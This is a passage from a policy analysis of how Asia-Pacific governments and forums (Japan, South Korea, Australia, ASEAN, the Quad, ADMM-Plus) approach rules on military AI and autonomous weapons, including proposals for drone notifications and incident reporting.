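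To pass the first review, the weapon must be usable in compliance with international and Japanese law, and it must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The ministry describes the second condition as current policy, which it may revise if international discussions produce better ideas.

The technical review has seven requirements. For the crewless boat, the officer would have to be able to intervene, and the controls would have to discourage blind trust in the software. The developers would have to check the data for harmful bias, record which data and algorithms they used, test the boat's reliability, guard against serious failures and design it for lawful use. Officials check compliance again at each milestone until development ends.

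The power to cancel a project makes this more demanding than a list of principles. That power also applies early, before a company has built a factory or the navy has planned around the weapon. India's framework has similar technical aims, but its published outline does not identify anyone who can stop a system that fails.

The rule on human involvement would allow a weapon with very little involvement, as long as there was some. The ministry adds that a forbidden weapon lacks "an appropriate level of human judgment" and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. It is unclear from the provisional English translation whether any one of these faults is enough for a ban or a weapon must have all of them. If it must have all of them, a weapon could escape the ban by avoiding just one, as it could under China's five conditions, though the technical review would still require operator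 control.

Decision-support software is also hard to classify. If a shipboard program passes targets directly to the ship's missiles, its output clearly affects a destructive function. But a separate program that gives an analyst a list of suspicious ships might count as low-risk, even if an officer later fires at the first ship on the list.

The guideline also covers only the research and development of systems that use machine learning. It does not govern how troops use a system after it enters service. A fully autonomous weapon that followed rules written by programmers would not meet the ministry's definition of AI, although Japan's general policy against such weapons would still apply.

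Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. The Japan Times pointed out that ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and that the process depends on how much companies disclose about AI they consider proprietary. For example, a company might refuse to hand over its training data, and reviewers would then have to judge the system mainly by how it behaves in tests.

According to Hinata-Yamaguchi, the ministry hoped the guideline's clear standards would attract Japanese universities and firms. Many of them have long avoided military work, partly because of the country's pacifist constitution and partly because they expect burdensome rules. The ministry also wanted to reassure allies who doubted that Japan could protect sensitive information after Chinese hackers broke into its defence network. It therefore has a reason to take the reviews seriously, since a scandal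 over an unsafe weapon would drive away universities, firms and allies.

### South Korea's diplomacy and its own defences

South Korea has worked mainly on international rules. It helped start the REAIM summits and joined the Netherlands in sponsoring the General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain. The first resolution, in 2024, did not require any government to change its weapons, but it asked all of them for their views. China, India and Pakistan publicly set out much of their current policy in reply.

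South Korea used its presidency of the UN Security Council in the same way in September 2025, when President Lee Jae-myung chaired a debate on AI and international security. Pakistan's defence minister spoke of autonomous munitions at that debate. A host can keep a subject on the agenda and bring together governments that rarely discuss it. South Korea is well placed to do this because it is an American ally that also trades heavily with China.

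South Korea's military plans are harder to reconcile with its diplomacy. Under a strategy called Kill Chain, it would destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack appeared imminent. Its forces would have to find mobile launchers and judge the North's intentions within minutes, and AI could help with both. But the Seoul Blueprint calls for operators to understand and trace their systems' outputs. If an officer took ten minutes to establish why the software had raised an alarm, the launcher might escape, but acting without that check could lead to an attack on a North Korean training exercise.

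South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. The defence ministry therefore decides how far to apply principles tested abroad, such as traceability, within South Korea. South Korean diplomats would have a stronger case if the ministry published a review process as specific as Japan's.

### Australia's legal reviews

Australia relies on its existing duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a government that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Australia joined the protocol in 1991. The United States has never ratified it, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

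Lawyers conducting such a review ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For most weapons the answers depend on fixed physical properties, such as the size of a warhead, but for an autonomous weapon they depend on software. If Australia wanted a crewless submarine that could attack by itself, the lawyers would need to know how often its sonar misidentified a ferry as a warship in the waters where the navy meant to use it. An update that changed the error rate could call for another review.

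In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described legal review as one part of a "system of control" that also includes design, testing, training, rules of engagement and the commander's orders. On this view, people can control a weapon through the decisions they make beforehand, even if nobody is watching when it attacks. The idea resembles the American emphasis on human judgment, but a treaty also requires Australia to carry out the legal review.

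Governments generally keep the reviews secret, so a neighbour has to trust that Australia asked the right questions. The reviews also test only whether a weapon is lawful, not whether it could start a war. A patrol drone that followed a Chinese submarine too closely might provoke an attack without breaking any law.

Australia's AI-specific rules are less firm. The policy that has governed AI in most federal agencies since September 2024 exempts the defence portfolio, which leaves the Defence Department to set its own requirements. In 2021 defence scientists published a method for assessing AI projects under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It included a checklist and a way of recording risks, but they offered it as a practical aid, not official policy. A future government could quietly drop such guidance, whereas dropping the legal review would mean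 breaking the protocol or withdrawing from it.

### Promoting norms while relying on American systems

Japan, South Korea and Australia all expect to fight alongside American forces, so they cannot depart far from American practice. They are under the most pressure to match American speed. In September 2026 Japan's defence ministry published an analysis of the war between the United States and Iran, in which American forces used AI to select targets and means of attack. An official warned that the two allies would find it hard to cooperate if Japan's forces could not keep up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry wanted to use AI as fully as possible while keeping people involved.

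Those aims could conflict during a missile attack. An American network might track twenty missiles and recommend which ones a Japanese destroyer should shoot down. The Japanese captain could insist on checking each recommendation, but if the network had divided the targets among several ships that were all expected to fire at once, the delay could let missiles through. The captain would still have formal control, but the design of the American system would largely determine how much time the captain had to decide.

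Japan's guideline would not help much, because it covers Japanese research and development, not finished American systems. If Japanese engineers built an American model into their own weapon, the guideline would apply, but the American company might not supply the required records of data and algorithms.

The allies have also lost American support for some of their diplomacy. In November 2025 the United States voted against the resolution on military AI that South Korea sponsored. Two years earlier, Japan, South Korea and Australia had joined Washington in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The draft would have ruled out weapons that could not comply with the laws of war and required governments to limit the risks of the rest. It added little to existing law, which made it easy for the Pentagon to accept. An ally that wants stricter rules must now either persuade Washington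 or go ahead without it.

But the United States also needs its allies, because it could not fight a long war over Taiwan without bases in Japan. Senator Gallego has warned that it could lose access to such bases because of an accident with an American weapon. Japan and Australia could ask for notice before American forces operate autonomous weapons from their territory, and for a summary of how the Pentagon tested the weapons. They could ask privately, without a treaty or a vote in Congress.

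Smaller powers would have a stronger position if they built more at home. In September 2025 Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks, which are large crewless submarines, for A$1.7 billion from the Australian arm of the American company Anduril. Local production may give Australian officials better access to the design, although American export rules could still restrict what the company shares.

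The allies have some time to settle these questions. Hinata-Yamaguchi considers Japan's progress modest so far and expects that Japanese forces will not be compatible with the most complex American command networks for a while. Japan has too few software specialists and a cautious bureaucracy, and it needs secure data centres and the electricity to run them. The allies will find it easier to agree on who may override a shared system before their officers depend on it.

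### What ASEAN's defence ministers promised

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on military AI at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. In it, they acknowledge that members' armed forces are already using AI. They list better precision among the benefits, and an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. The table lists the statement's four commitments (ASEAN, 2025).

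| What the ministers promised | What they left open |
|---|---|
| To promote accountable and responsible use of AI, and ensure that responsibility never passes to machines | Which uses would be irresponsible, and who would judge |
| To cooperate on research, training and technology transfer, and narrow the gaps between members | Who would pay, and which technology members would share |
| To build knowledge together, including through ASEAN's cyber defence bodies | Whether those bodies would deal with weapons as well as networks |
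| To encourage expert groups that include outside partners to discuss AI "where appropriate" | Whether any group has to do so |

The first commitment closely follows the wording of the Seoul Blueprint. ASEAN decides by consensus, so every member, including China's closest partners in the region, approved language from a summit that China did not support. South Korea's diplomacy had therefore influenced countries that did not sign the Blueprint.

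The other three commitments are mainly about learning to use AI, which reflects differences in members' military technology. Singapore has tested drones and robotic ground vehicles in exercises in the United States and is developing crewless naval craft, while Indonesia has bought AI-enabled radars from the French company Thales and surveillance drones from Turkey, according to Priyandita's *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour*. Poorer members have much less, and are unlikely to put effort into rules for machines they cannot afford unless they also get help with the technology.

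The statement does not mention autonomous weapons, so a member could buy one and deploy it on a disputed border without breaching it. Human control appears only in the preamble, where the ministers accept the need for safeguards, including some on "human judgement and control" when force is used. They set no deadline for any of the four commitments and did not arrange to report on them or review them. They also did not agree to tell one another about new systems or warn of accidents.

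### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The boldest proposals came from defence institutes. In August 2025 representatives of nine ASEAN countries met in Chonburi, Thailand, through NADI, a Track II network that advises ASEAN's defence ministers. Several speakers were serving officers, so the meeting was closer to government than most academic workshops. Cambodia, which had fought Thailand along their border the month before, did not attend.

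Speakers disagreed over how far to go. One from Indonesia's defence university wanted a binding regional code with limits on how armed forces could use AI. A Malaysian defence institute favoured common guidelines first and binding regional policies in the long term. Vietnam's speaker called for a code to provide a legal foundation. But a speaker from Malaysia's defence university wanted to add AI to the existing cyber defence network instead of creating a new body, and Singapore's speaker also preferred to work through existing groups. The meeting's recommendations, in NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025), include a Code of Responsible Military AI and a long-term roadmap, but do not use the word "binding".

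The ministers have not taken up the code. The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025) reports that on 30 October 2025, as the ministers gathered in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, said that AI "must enhance security, not create new risks". Their declaration the next day (ASEAN, 2025) only "welcomed" the February statement, praising it for promoting "collective defence capabilities in AI" without mentioning restraint. The ministers did adopt a roadmap for the cyber defence network, one of the bodies they had chosen in February to build knowledge of AI.

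Later steps have mostly concerned disaster relief. ASEAN's army chiefs endorsed AI for that purpose in November 2025, in a statement published by Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2025). A year later India and ASEAN promised to use AI responsibly to assess disaster risks, give early warning and coordinate responses, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). This is useful in a region prone to typhoons and earthquakes. It also lets armies learn about one another's systems without revealing how they would fight, but it does not reduce the danger from armed drones.

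The Philippines named AI among its defence priorities before it took over the ASEAN chair for 2026, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). Its year as chair produced little on military AI. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) describes the ministers' meetings in Cebu in October but mentions no decision on the subject.

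Singapore will lead ASEAN's defence meetings in 2027. It also plans to work with Washington and its neighbours on a framework for US-ASEAN defence cooperation, according to The Star's *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-Asean defence framework amid regional sensitivities* (2026). This could lead to practical rules on crewless craft if members wary of taking sides accept them.

### Singapore's principles, the Philippines' treaty and New Zealand

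Singapore and the Philippines both backed the February statement, but they want different things from international rules. In 2021 Singapore's defence ministry adopted four preliminary principles for its own military AI, which should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. Developers and users are accountable for the results, and engineers must test a system for its intended purpose and protect it against attack. Singapore has also endorsed the American declaration and helped host the Seoul summit.

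Voluntary principles suit Singapore, a small, rich country that depends on technology. It has a conscript force and a low birth rate, so it will have too few soldiers for some work that machines can do. It buys many of its weapons from the United States and has close economic ties with China. Voluntary principles let it improve its own practice without taking a position in Geneva that either country might resent, and it can update them as quickly as the technology changes.

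The Philippines wants a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. It joined a group of mostly Latin American and African countries in proposing a new protocol to the CCW, and in December 2023 it hosted a regional meeting on the subject in Manila. Its armed forces are far weaker than China's, and its sailors regularly face Chinese ships at close quarters. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coastguard vessel collided while chasing a Philippine patrol boat near Scarborough Shoal, even though both had crews who could see what was happening. Manila has good reason to want firm rules before uncrewed ships take part in such encounters.

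The Philippines has benefited from a treaty ruling that China ignored. In 2016 an international tribunal applying the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. The Philippines has used the ruling ever since to win diplomatic support and to justify joint patrols with other navies. A treaty on autonomous weapons might work similarly. It could not stop China from using such weapons, but it would give the Philippines a clear breach to point to, which voluntary principles would not.

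The Philippines also relies on the United States, which has supplied the Philippine navy with small robot boats. These can watch a reef without putting sailors in danger, and the treaty Manila supports would allow them as long as people controlled any use of force. An American offer of weapons that could attack without human approval would test Manila's support for the treaty.

Since 2021, New Zealand's policy has been to seek new international law that bans some autonomous weapons and controls others. It was still pressing for treaty negotiations at the November 2026 review conference. New Zealand gives up less by taking this position than its neighbours would, because it has small armed forces and no hostile country nearby. But its forces work closely with Australia's, and joint operations could become more complicated if New Zealand joined a treaty without Australia and Australian weapons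 did not meet its terms.

### Whether ASEAN's consensus can produce more than words

Critics of ASEAN can call the February statement typical. Any member can block a text, so the ministers choose verbs such as "promote" and "encourage", which oblige nobody to act. At the NADI meeting, even a brigadier general from Myanmar, whose military government has benefited from ASEAN's principle of non-interference, said that consensus preserves unity but can slow things down. Military AI is changing far too fast for negotiations as slow as those over the South China Sea. ASEAN and China agreed in 2002 to work towards a code of conduct there, and in October 2025 the defence ministers were still looking forward to its "early conclusion".

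Priyandita similarly criticises the governments themselves for urging restraint on others while their own armies and police adopt AI with little oversight. Each government could write rules on how people take part in decisions to use force, and let its parliament and independent experts scrutinise them. Because none of this needs the other members' consent, ASEAN's reliance on consensus explains its lack of a binding code but not why a particular government has no published policy.

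Defenders reply that shared training and vocabulary have to come first. At the Chonburi meeting, for example, a researcher from Brunei's defence ministry praised the three-page February statement for underlining "human-in-the-loop" oversight, which normally means that a person approves each attack. The ministers had written only of measures relating to human judgement and control, which could also describe a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. If a specialist from a member state can read the statement so differently from its text, a binding code in the same language would produce disputes about what governments had signed.

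ASEAN has also turned cautious beginnings into practical arrangements before. Its defence ministries have a direct communications link and guidelines for encounters between military aircraft, neither of which depends on resolving the ownership of disputed reefs. ASEAN was also the first regional organisation to accept, in principle, the UN's eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, which gave its members common terms for discussing attacks on one another's networks.

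A commentary published in August 2025 by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes how the same approach could work for AI. Navies would first use AI in a maritime security exercise, for example to predict a ship's intentions from its movements. They would then draw on that experience to agree to warn one another before deploying drones near maritime borders and to maintain a minimum level of human oversight. Seeing the software make errors, such as mistaking a fishing fleet for smugglers, would help navies decide what to ask for in an agreement.

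The defenders are right about the order, but they have set no date for moving from one step to the next. Training can go on for years without leading to a rule, and armies that train together on AI may simply get better at using it. The ministers could avoid this by choosing one modest duty now. Giving notice of drone flights near a border would be a good choice because it requires no agreement on what human control means. A government would only have to give a time, an area and a telephone number, and the other side could check whether the drones appeared as announced. The conflict between Thailand and Cambodia, whose ceasefire ASEAN sent observers to monitor, has already shown that smaller powers need such measures too.

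## Which governments should be at the table

Governments that want rules on military AI have to decide whom to make them with. They could begin with like-minded states, as in the Quad, and invite others once the rules work. They could include most of the region through the ADMM-Plus, where ASEAN's defence ministers meet those of eight partners, including the United States and China. Or Washington and Beijing could agree first and let others join later.

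Each group leaves out at least one government that could be involved in an accident. The table shows which of the main rivals in five dangerous disputes belong to each group.

| Dispute | In the Quad | In the ADMM-Plus | In US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | United States | United States, China | United States, China |
| South China Sea | United States | United States, China, Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei | United States, China |
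| Korean peninsula | United States | United States, China, South Korea | United States, China |
| Himalayan border | India | India, China | China |
| Kashmir | India | India | Neither India nor Pakistan |

Taiwan, North Korea and Pakistan belong to none of these groups. The broadest regular meeting of the region's defence ministers therefore includes India but not Pakistan, though both would be parties to any drone war over Kashmir. North Korea and Pakistan belong to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a yearly meeting of foreign ministers, but North Korea did not attend in 2025.

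### The case for starting with friends

Friendly governments can share information that rivals can't. Japan could show Australia how often its software mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol craft, because Australia has no reason to exploit the weakness, but it would not show China. Friendly governments also spend less time arguing over definitions, and they can use their buying power. If the four Quad governments all demanded the same test records before buying a drone, manufacturers might find it cheaper to keep those records for every customer. The standard could then spread to countries that had not signed any agreement.

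The Missile Technology Control Regime is a precedent. Seven rich democracies set it up in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and their parts, and it now has 35 members. China is not a member but has promised to follow some of the rules.

In 1992 the United States used the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime to punish India's space agency for buying rocket-engine technology from Russia. India joined the regime in 2016, but the experience helps explain why it still complains of "technology denial", and why China objects to rules that a few countries write for everyone else. A small group can admit more members later, but the countries left out may first encounter it when it refuses to sell them something.

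Many officials and experts in Southeast Asia are wary of the Quad for a related reason. Manantan, Govella and colleagues (2025) summarise an October 2024 Track 1.5 meeting of people from the Quad countries, Singapore and the Philippines, which the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, helped to organise. They describe a longstanding unease in ASEAN about the Quad's talk of "like-mindedness", which seems to divide the region into us and them. Japan and Australia worried that China would misuse AI for military purposes, while Southeast Asian countries saw China more as a chance to develop their digital economies than as a threat.

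The US State Department funded the project, so its organisers had little reason to exaggerate the Quad's unpopularity. They also chose two of the Southeast Asian countries most likely to work with the Quad. Even so, they recommended engaging China under suitable safeguards, because completely cutting economic ties was not feasible in the near future.

The summary also calls for adversarial testing of military and civilian AI systems, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. A group of friendly governments could adopt this practical measure quickly, but the Quad members have not announced it.

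### What the Quad has promised on AI

The Quad has worked on AI since 2021, when its leaders published principles on technology. The leaders wanted democratic values and human rights to guide how people design and use technology, and they opposed its misuse for authoritarian surveillance. The principles also covered secure products and the theft of technology, but they did not set rules for armed forces.

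Later commitments have been more practical. In July 2025 the Quad foreign ministers promised to expand their work on AI, semiconductors and technical standards. The May 2026 entries in the table below come from a joint statement (Quad, 2026) and a factsheet published the same day (Quad, 2026). *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) is the source for the details of the October meeting in Atlanta.

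| Date | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Technology principles, and a contact group on technical standards for AI | Shared values and compatible products |
| July 2025 | More work on AI and related technologies | Secure and trusted digital infrastructure |
| May 2026 | More than $6 million for six research projects | Better crop yields and pest control |
| May 2026 | Support for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative | Reliable supplies of minerals, chips and computing power |
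| October 2026 | More than $85 million in technical and financial assistance, partly through a new "SI Accelerator" | Access to trusted technology across the region |
| November 2026 | The leaders' endorsement of the Accelerator | Access to AI, its deployment and technical help |

The ministers said they intended to provide the $85 million but did not specify how much each country would pay or who would receive it. They described its purpose as access to trusted technology, so some of the money may go to things other than AI. They also planned to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware before a shortage occurred.

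All this may be useful to a country that wants an alternative to Chinese suppliers. A Pacific health ministry, for example, could get help buying a system and training people to use it, but the country's navy would learn nothing about whether it could trust a targeting program.

The Quad's leaders created a working group on critical and emerging technology in March 2021, followed that September by the contact group on AI standards. A technical standard might specify how to measure a program's error rate, while a norm would settle how low the rate must be before a commander may rely on the program to choose a target, and whether a person must check the result. Neither group appears to have published any rules on military use, so some descriptions of the Quad overstate the public record when they say it has an AI working group that deals with norms.

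The recent standards work is even further from weapons. In May 2026 the Quad ministers announced projects on communications networks and digital identity, and a Track 1.5 meeting on training specialists in standards. Neither their joint statement nor the leaders' statement in November mentions an AI working group.

### Why the leaders left out military AI

In the Manila statement of 17 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister of Australia, the leaders did not mention autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, human control or AI accidents. They have not explained why, so the reasons below are inferences from their other positions.

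The most likely reason is that the members disagree about international rules. Japan and Australia endorsed the American political declaration on military AI, but India did not. By November 2025 the United States was voting against UN resolutions on the subject. A sentence supporting the UN's work could have offended the United States, and one supporting the declaration could have offended India.

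That cannot be the whole explanation, because all four governments accept that people should answer for what their weapons do, and they could have written one bland sentence saying so. Perhaps none of them saw much to gain from it. They do not expect to fight one another, and the government they worry about most was absent. A promise to warn a rival about a runaway drone makes sense only if the rival is there to make the same promise.

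The four Quad governments can easily announce money for AI access together, but members have other places to work on military AI. Australia and the United States do so with Britain through AUKUS, their defence technology partnership. In April 2023 the three countries flew drones together and exchanged AI models during the flight. India, which avoids alliances, might resist moving such work into the Quad. The Quad's future has also been uncertain. A leaders' summit planned for India in 2025 did not take place, and Stimson Center's *Takeaways from the Quad Foreign Ministers Meeting* (2026) mentions "looming questions" about whether the group would continue.

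Reluctance to discuss military matters is a weaker explanation. In May the ministers condemned dangerous manoeuvres by military aircraft and the militarisation of disputed features in the South China Sea. They usually avoid naming China when they criticise it. After the Atlanta meeting they expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion without naming Beijing, according to *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (Shalal, 2026). They could have written about the dangers of military AI without naming China, too.

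The Quad may soon need its own rules on military AI, because its members are starting to monitor the sea together. Under a new maritime surveillance project, they intend to share real-time information about ships, and their patrol aircraft are due to fly in a joint Quad exercise for the first time in 2027. Quad ministers want the project to use "latest technological developments", which could well include AI.

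Suppose an American program labels a Chinese survey ship as a warship, and the label reaches all four Quad navies. An Indian analyst checks with an Australian colleague, who sees the same label, and each takes this as confirmation even though both labels come from the same mistake. The Quad could reduce this risk by marking every identification made by software until a person has checked it. It could do this without China's consent, and its members would not have to agree about a treaty.

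### The case for including the whole region

Unlike the Quad, the ADMM-Plus includes both China and four of the Southeast Asian states that dispute China's maritime claims. ASEAN runs the meetings, so neither Beijing nor Washington can easily dismiss the result as the other's project. Decisions require consensus, so Brunei has the same formal power to block a text as China, and any member would find it hard to disown a rule the group had adopted.

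The forum has helped to spread practical rules before. In 2018 the eight partners supported in principle ASEAN's guidelines for encounters between military aircraft. But in 2015 the ministers failed to issue a joint statement because they could not agree on whether to mention the South China Sea.

The forum has done very little on AI. Its ministers met in Kuala Lumpur on 1 November 2025, a day after ASEAN's own ministers had welcomed their earlier statement on military AI. The forum's joint statement (ADMM-Plus, 2025) refers to "emerging, increasingly complex and interconnected security challenges" but does not mention AI. The ministers promised to continue confidence-building measures and described their cooperation as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding".

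The reason again has to be inferred. Five days later the United States and Russia voted against both UN resolutions on AI in the military domain and in nuclear command. Either could have blocked a similar sentence in Kuala Lumpur. Nobody may have proposed one, however, since the statement marked the forum's fifteenth anniversary and was mostly about its general purpose.

The forum does much of its work through seven expert groups, which cover disaster relief, maritime security, military medicine, counter-terrorism, peacekeeping, mine clearance and cyber security. None is devoted to AI, but the maritime group could practise what a frigate should do when a crewless boat does not answer its radio calls. The ministers also want all members to communicate quickly, including through ASEAN's direct link between defence ministries. A ministry could use that link to report that it had lost contact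 with a drone and say where it was heading.

Such work would suit the ADMM-Plus better than a debate about principles. The United States opposes new global rules on military AI, but it can take part in an exercise without changing that position.

### The quarrel over Cebu

The next meeting showed how easily an unrelated dispute can affect who attends. When the ADMM-Plus met in Cebu, Philippines, on 29 October 2026, China sent Senior Captain Yang Lei, its defence attaché in Manila, instead of its defence minister. This was China's lowest-level representation since the forum began in 2010, according to *Chinese defense ministry slams Philippines for obstructing China’s participation in ADMM-Plus* (Guo, 2026).

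The two governments give different accounts of why this happened. Zhang Xiaogang, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, accused the Philippines of creating "numerous obstacles" to China's participation and abusing its position as host, and said that most ASEAN countries had objected. *How the Philippines put up barriers to China’s participation in ADMM-Plus* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Manila sent the invitation less than a week before the meeting and treated China differently from other members in registration and protocol. An unnamed source in the article said the Philippines had shown in earlier planning meetings that it did not want to invite China.

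The Philippines rejected the accusation (Ariffin, 2026, *Philippines rejects China's claim that it imposed 'obstacles' to ASEAN defence meeting*). Its defence ministry said it had invited its Chinese counterpart. Defence Secretary Gilberto Teodoro, who chaired the meeting, said the complaint was China's position, "not ASEAN's position", and that no ASEAN member had raised such concerns with him.

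The Philippine defence ministry and the Global Times both report that Manila sent an invitation, so the main factual question is when it did so. A dated letter could answer that, but neither side appears to have published one. It is harder to establish whether other ASEAN members objected, and even the Global Times acknowledged that it could not verify whether they had complained to Teodoro.

The newspaper also reported that nine countries, including the United States, Russia, Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia, sent no defence minister. It quoted a Chinese military expert who took these absences as a silent protest against the host. That is unconvincing in the American case, because US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth skipped only the meeting that included China. He had met ASEAN's ministers in Cebu the day before and proposed a new framework for defence cooperation, according to *Gibo pushes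 rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026).

Public accounts do not show that anyone in Cebu discussed AI. Teodoro's three opening priorities were international law, continued practical cooperation, and food and energy security. Singapore's defence ministry reported an exchange of views on geopolitics and regional security, and AsiaOne's summary of its account does not mention AI. A minister might have raised the subject behind closed doors, but the meeting was poorly placed to agree on anything new about it because China was represented by an attaché and Hegseth was absent.

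China has an interest in presenting the meeting as a failure. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *ADMM‑Plus convenes with China topics being exploited* (2026) called it "geopolitical bloc-building". But one of them, Zhang, also called the ADMM-Plus the highest-level and largest mechanism for security dialogue in the Asia-Pacific, and China did send a representative. Beijing appears to want the forum to continue under a different chair.

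Singapore took over as the forum's chair when the Cebu meeting closed. Its defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, told the meeting that the region needed an "overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties". That could mean two or three countries trying out a measure such as drone notifications, which others could adopt if it worked. The countries could present their results to the full forum, and no member would have to wait for the other eighteen before acting.

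### What the forums in Beijing and Singapore add

Officials who cannot negotiate can still meet at security conferences. China's armed forces use the Beijing Xiangshan Forum to present their views and receive foreign officers and experts. About 2,000 guests from more than 100 countries, regions and organisations attended in September 2026, according to the Global Times report *Indian experts highlight AI, maritime cooperation with China* (Feng, 2026).

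The most interesting development for military AI was that India's three defence attachés all attended, for the first time in recent years. Chinese and Indian negotiators had held a round of border talks three weeks earlier, and the attachés' attendance seemed to be part of the same effort to improve relations. It let serving officers hear the discussion for themselves, but it does not signal a change in India's policy on AI.

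Ravindra Singh Panwar, a retired Indian lieutenant general who works on AI, said he had discussed AI governance with Chinese, American and other delegations, including nuclear and chemical weapons and threats to human survival. He has taken part in unofficial (Track II) talks for four years, meeting Chinese counterparts online every four to six weeks and in person at least twice a year. India and China have no known official talks on military AI.

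Such regular contact has some value because, if an Indian drone crossed the Himalayan border again, each government would know somebody who could explain how the other side thinks about software failures. But Panwar cannot promise anything on India's behalf, and his account comes from a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in showing that foreigners welcome cooperation with Beijing. When Sujan Chinoy called for global norms on military AI at the forum, he was likewise giving one expert's opinion.

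The Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore attracts more Western ministers. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, organises it each year. Ministers give speeches and meet privately but do not negotiate a joint statement, so the 2026 dialogue produced no agreed regional text on military AI. China does not always send its defence minister, and in 2025 it sent a delegation from its National Defense University instead.

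Both conferences could help prepare an agreement. Officials from two rival navies could meet privately in Singapore to ask whether the other side would accept notice of drone flights, and take the idea to the ADMM-Plus if it would. If the other side refused, nobody would have to defend the proposal in public.

### A compact without the United States or China

Some smaller powers might prefer not to wait for the United States or China. In February 2025, after the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, The Strategist proposed a regional AI compact that would start with Japan, India, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, which have enough technical skill to shape the rules. The compact would respect democratic values and promote responsible innovation, but would also recognise the "security and military dynamics of AI". Its supporters argue that a single global system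 is not feasible, and that countries without a model of their own will end up with an American or Chinese one.

The idea is attractive because these five governments buy and build advanced weapons, and none of them wants to choose between Washington and Beijing on every technical question. But the proposal is only a paragraph in a commentary, and it does not specify what a member's armed forces would have to do or what would happen if a member refused.

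Its membership is also awkward. The compact would leave out the Philippines and Vietnam, whose ships meet China's in disputed waters, and Indonesia, the largest country in ASEAN. Its reference to democratic values could revive Southeast Asian unease about the Quad. India has declined to endorse several voluntary texts on military AI and may be no readier to accept this one. Above all, the compact could not restrain the American and Chinese forces most likely to meet in a crisis.

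A narrower version would avoid most of these problems. The five could agree on what they will ask of any company that sells them military AI. Before buying a patrol drone, for instance, each navy could demand the drone's error rate in tropical waters, a record of what its sensors detected before each alert, and a promise of notice before any software update. A supplier might refuse Singapore alone but would find it harder to refuse all five. Other countries could use the same list without joining the agreement. American export rules might still prevent a company from handing over some of the records, so the five would need cooperation from the US government, which would not be a signatory.

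RSIS's proposal, which starts with naval exercises and then moves to warnings about drones, is better suited to the states that share disputed waters. The two approaches are compatible because RSIS's covers how a navy behaves at sea, while the other covers what it buys.

### The case for leaving it to Washington and Beijing

The argument for two-party talks is that a war between the United States and China would be the worst that military AI could help to start in the region, and only they can negotiate limits on their own forces. Two governments can also speak more frankly than nineteen. An American admiral might explain to a Chinese counterpart how a robot boat behaves when it loses its signal, but would be unlikely to do so with Russia in the room.

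Cold War experience offers some support for this. After Washington and Moscow signed their Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, other countries copied it. Britain signed one with the Soviet Union in 1986, Japan signed one with Russia in 1993, and South Korea followed in 1994. Each pair of rivals could adapt a text that already worked, so nobody had to negotiate a treaty for the whole region.

In the same period, Washington and Moscow wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together before they presented it to others, and India still refuses to join. India could respond the same way to a US-Chinese text on military AI. Such a text would also fit badly with China's own demand that every country have a say in the rules.

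American allies worry instead that Trump and Xi could settle matters affecting them without them in the room. Trump called a 2025 meeting with Xi "the G2", a term that implies the two countries lead the world together. A promise about American drones near China could change the defence of Japan, where many of those drones might be based. The United States could reduce this fear by consulting Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines before each round of talks and briefing them afterwards.

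A regional agreement can come before one between China and the United States. In 2014 the navies of 21 Pacific countries, including both powers, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in the Chinese port of Qingdao. The voluntary code gives ships' crews standard signals and radio phrases. Seven months later the two governments used its wording in their own understanding on encounters between their warships.

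The code would be a sensible place to begin again. It relies on somebody aboard to answer the radio, so crewless ships will need another way to identify themselves and show that they have received a message. The navies that adopted the code could write a supplement together to cover this. Two gaps would remain, because India only observes their meetings and the code does not bind coastguards, which are involved in many of the clashes in the South China Sea.

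Two-party talks also have a gap, since they can leave out the government that gave a craft its orders. If a Philippine robot boat rammed a Chinese coastguard ship, Beijing might call Washington, which supplied the boat and has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. But the Americans might not know the boat's orders and would then have to call Manila. The United States and China could publish the form they use to report AI incidents, so that Manila could use it to report directly to Beijing. The form would include the craft's position, its last order and whether anyone can still stop it.

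## Whether the US-China talks would help in a crisis

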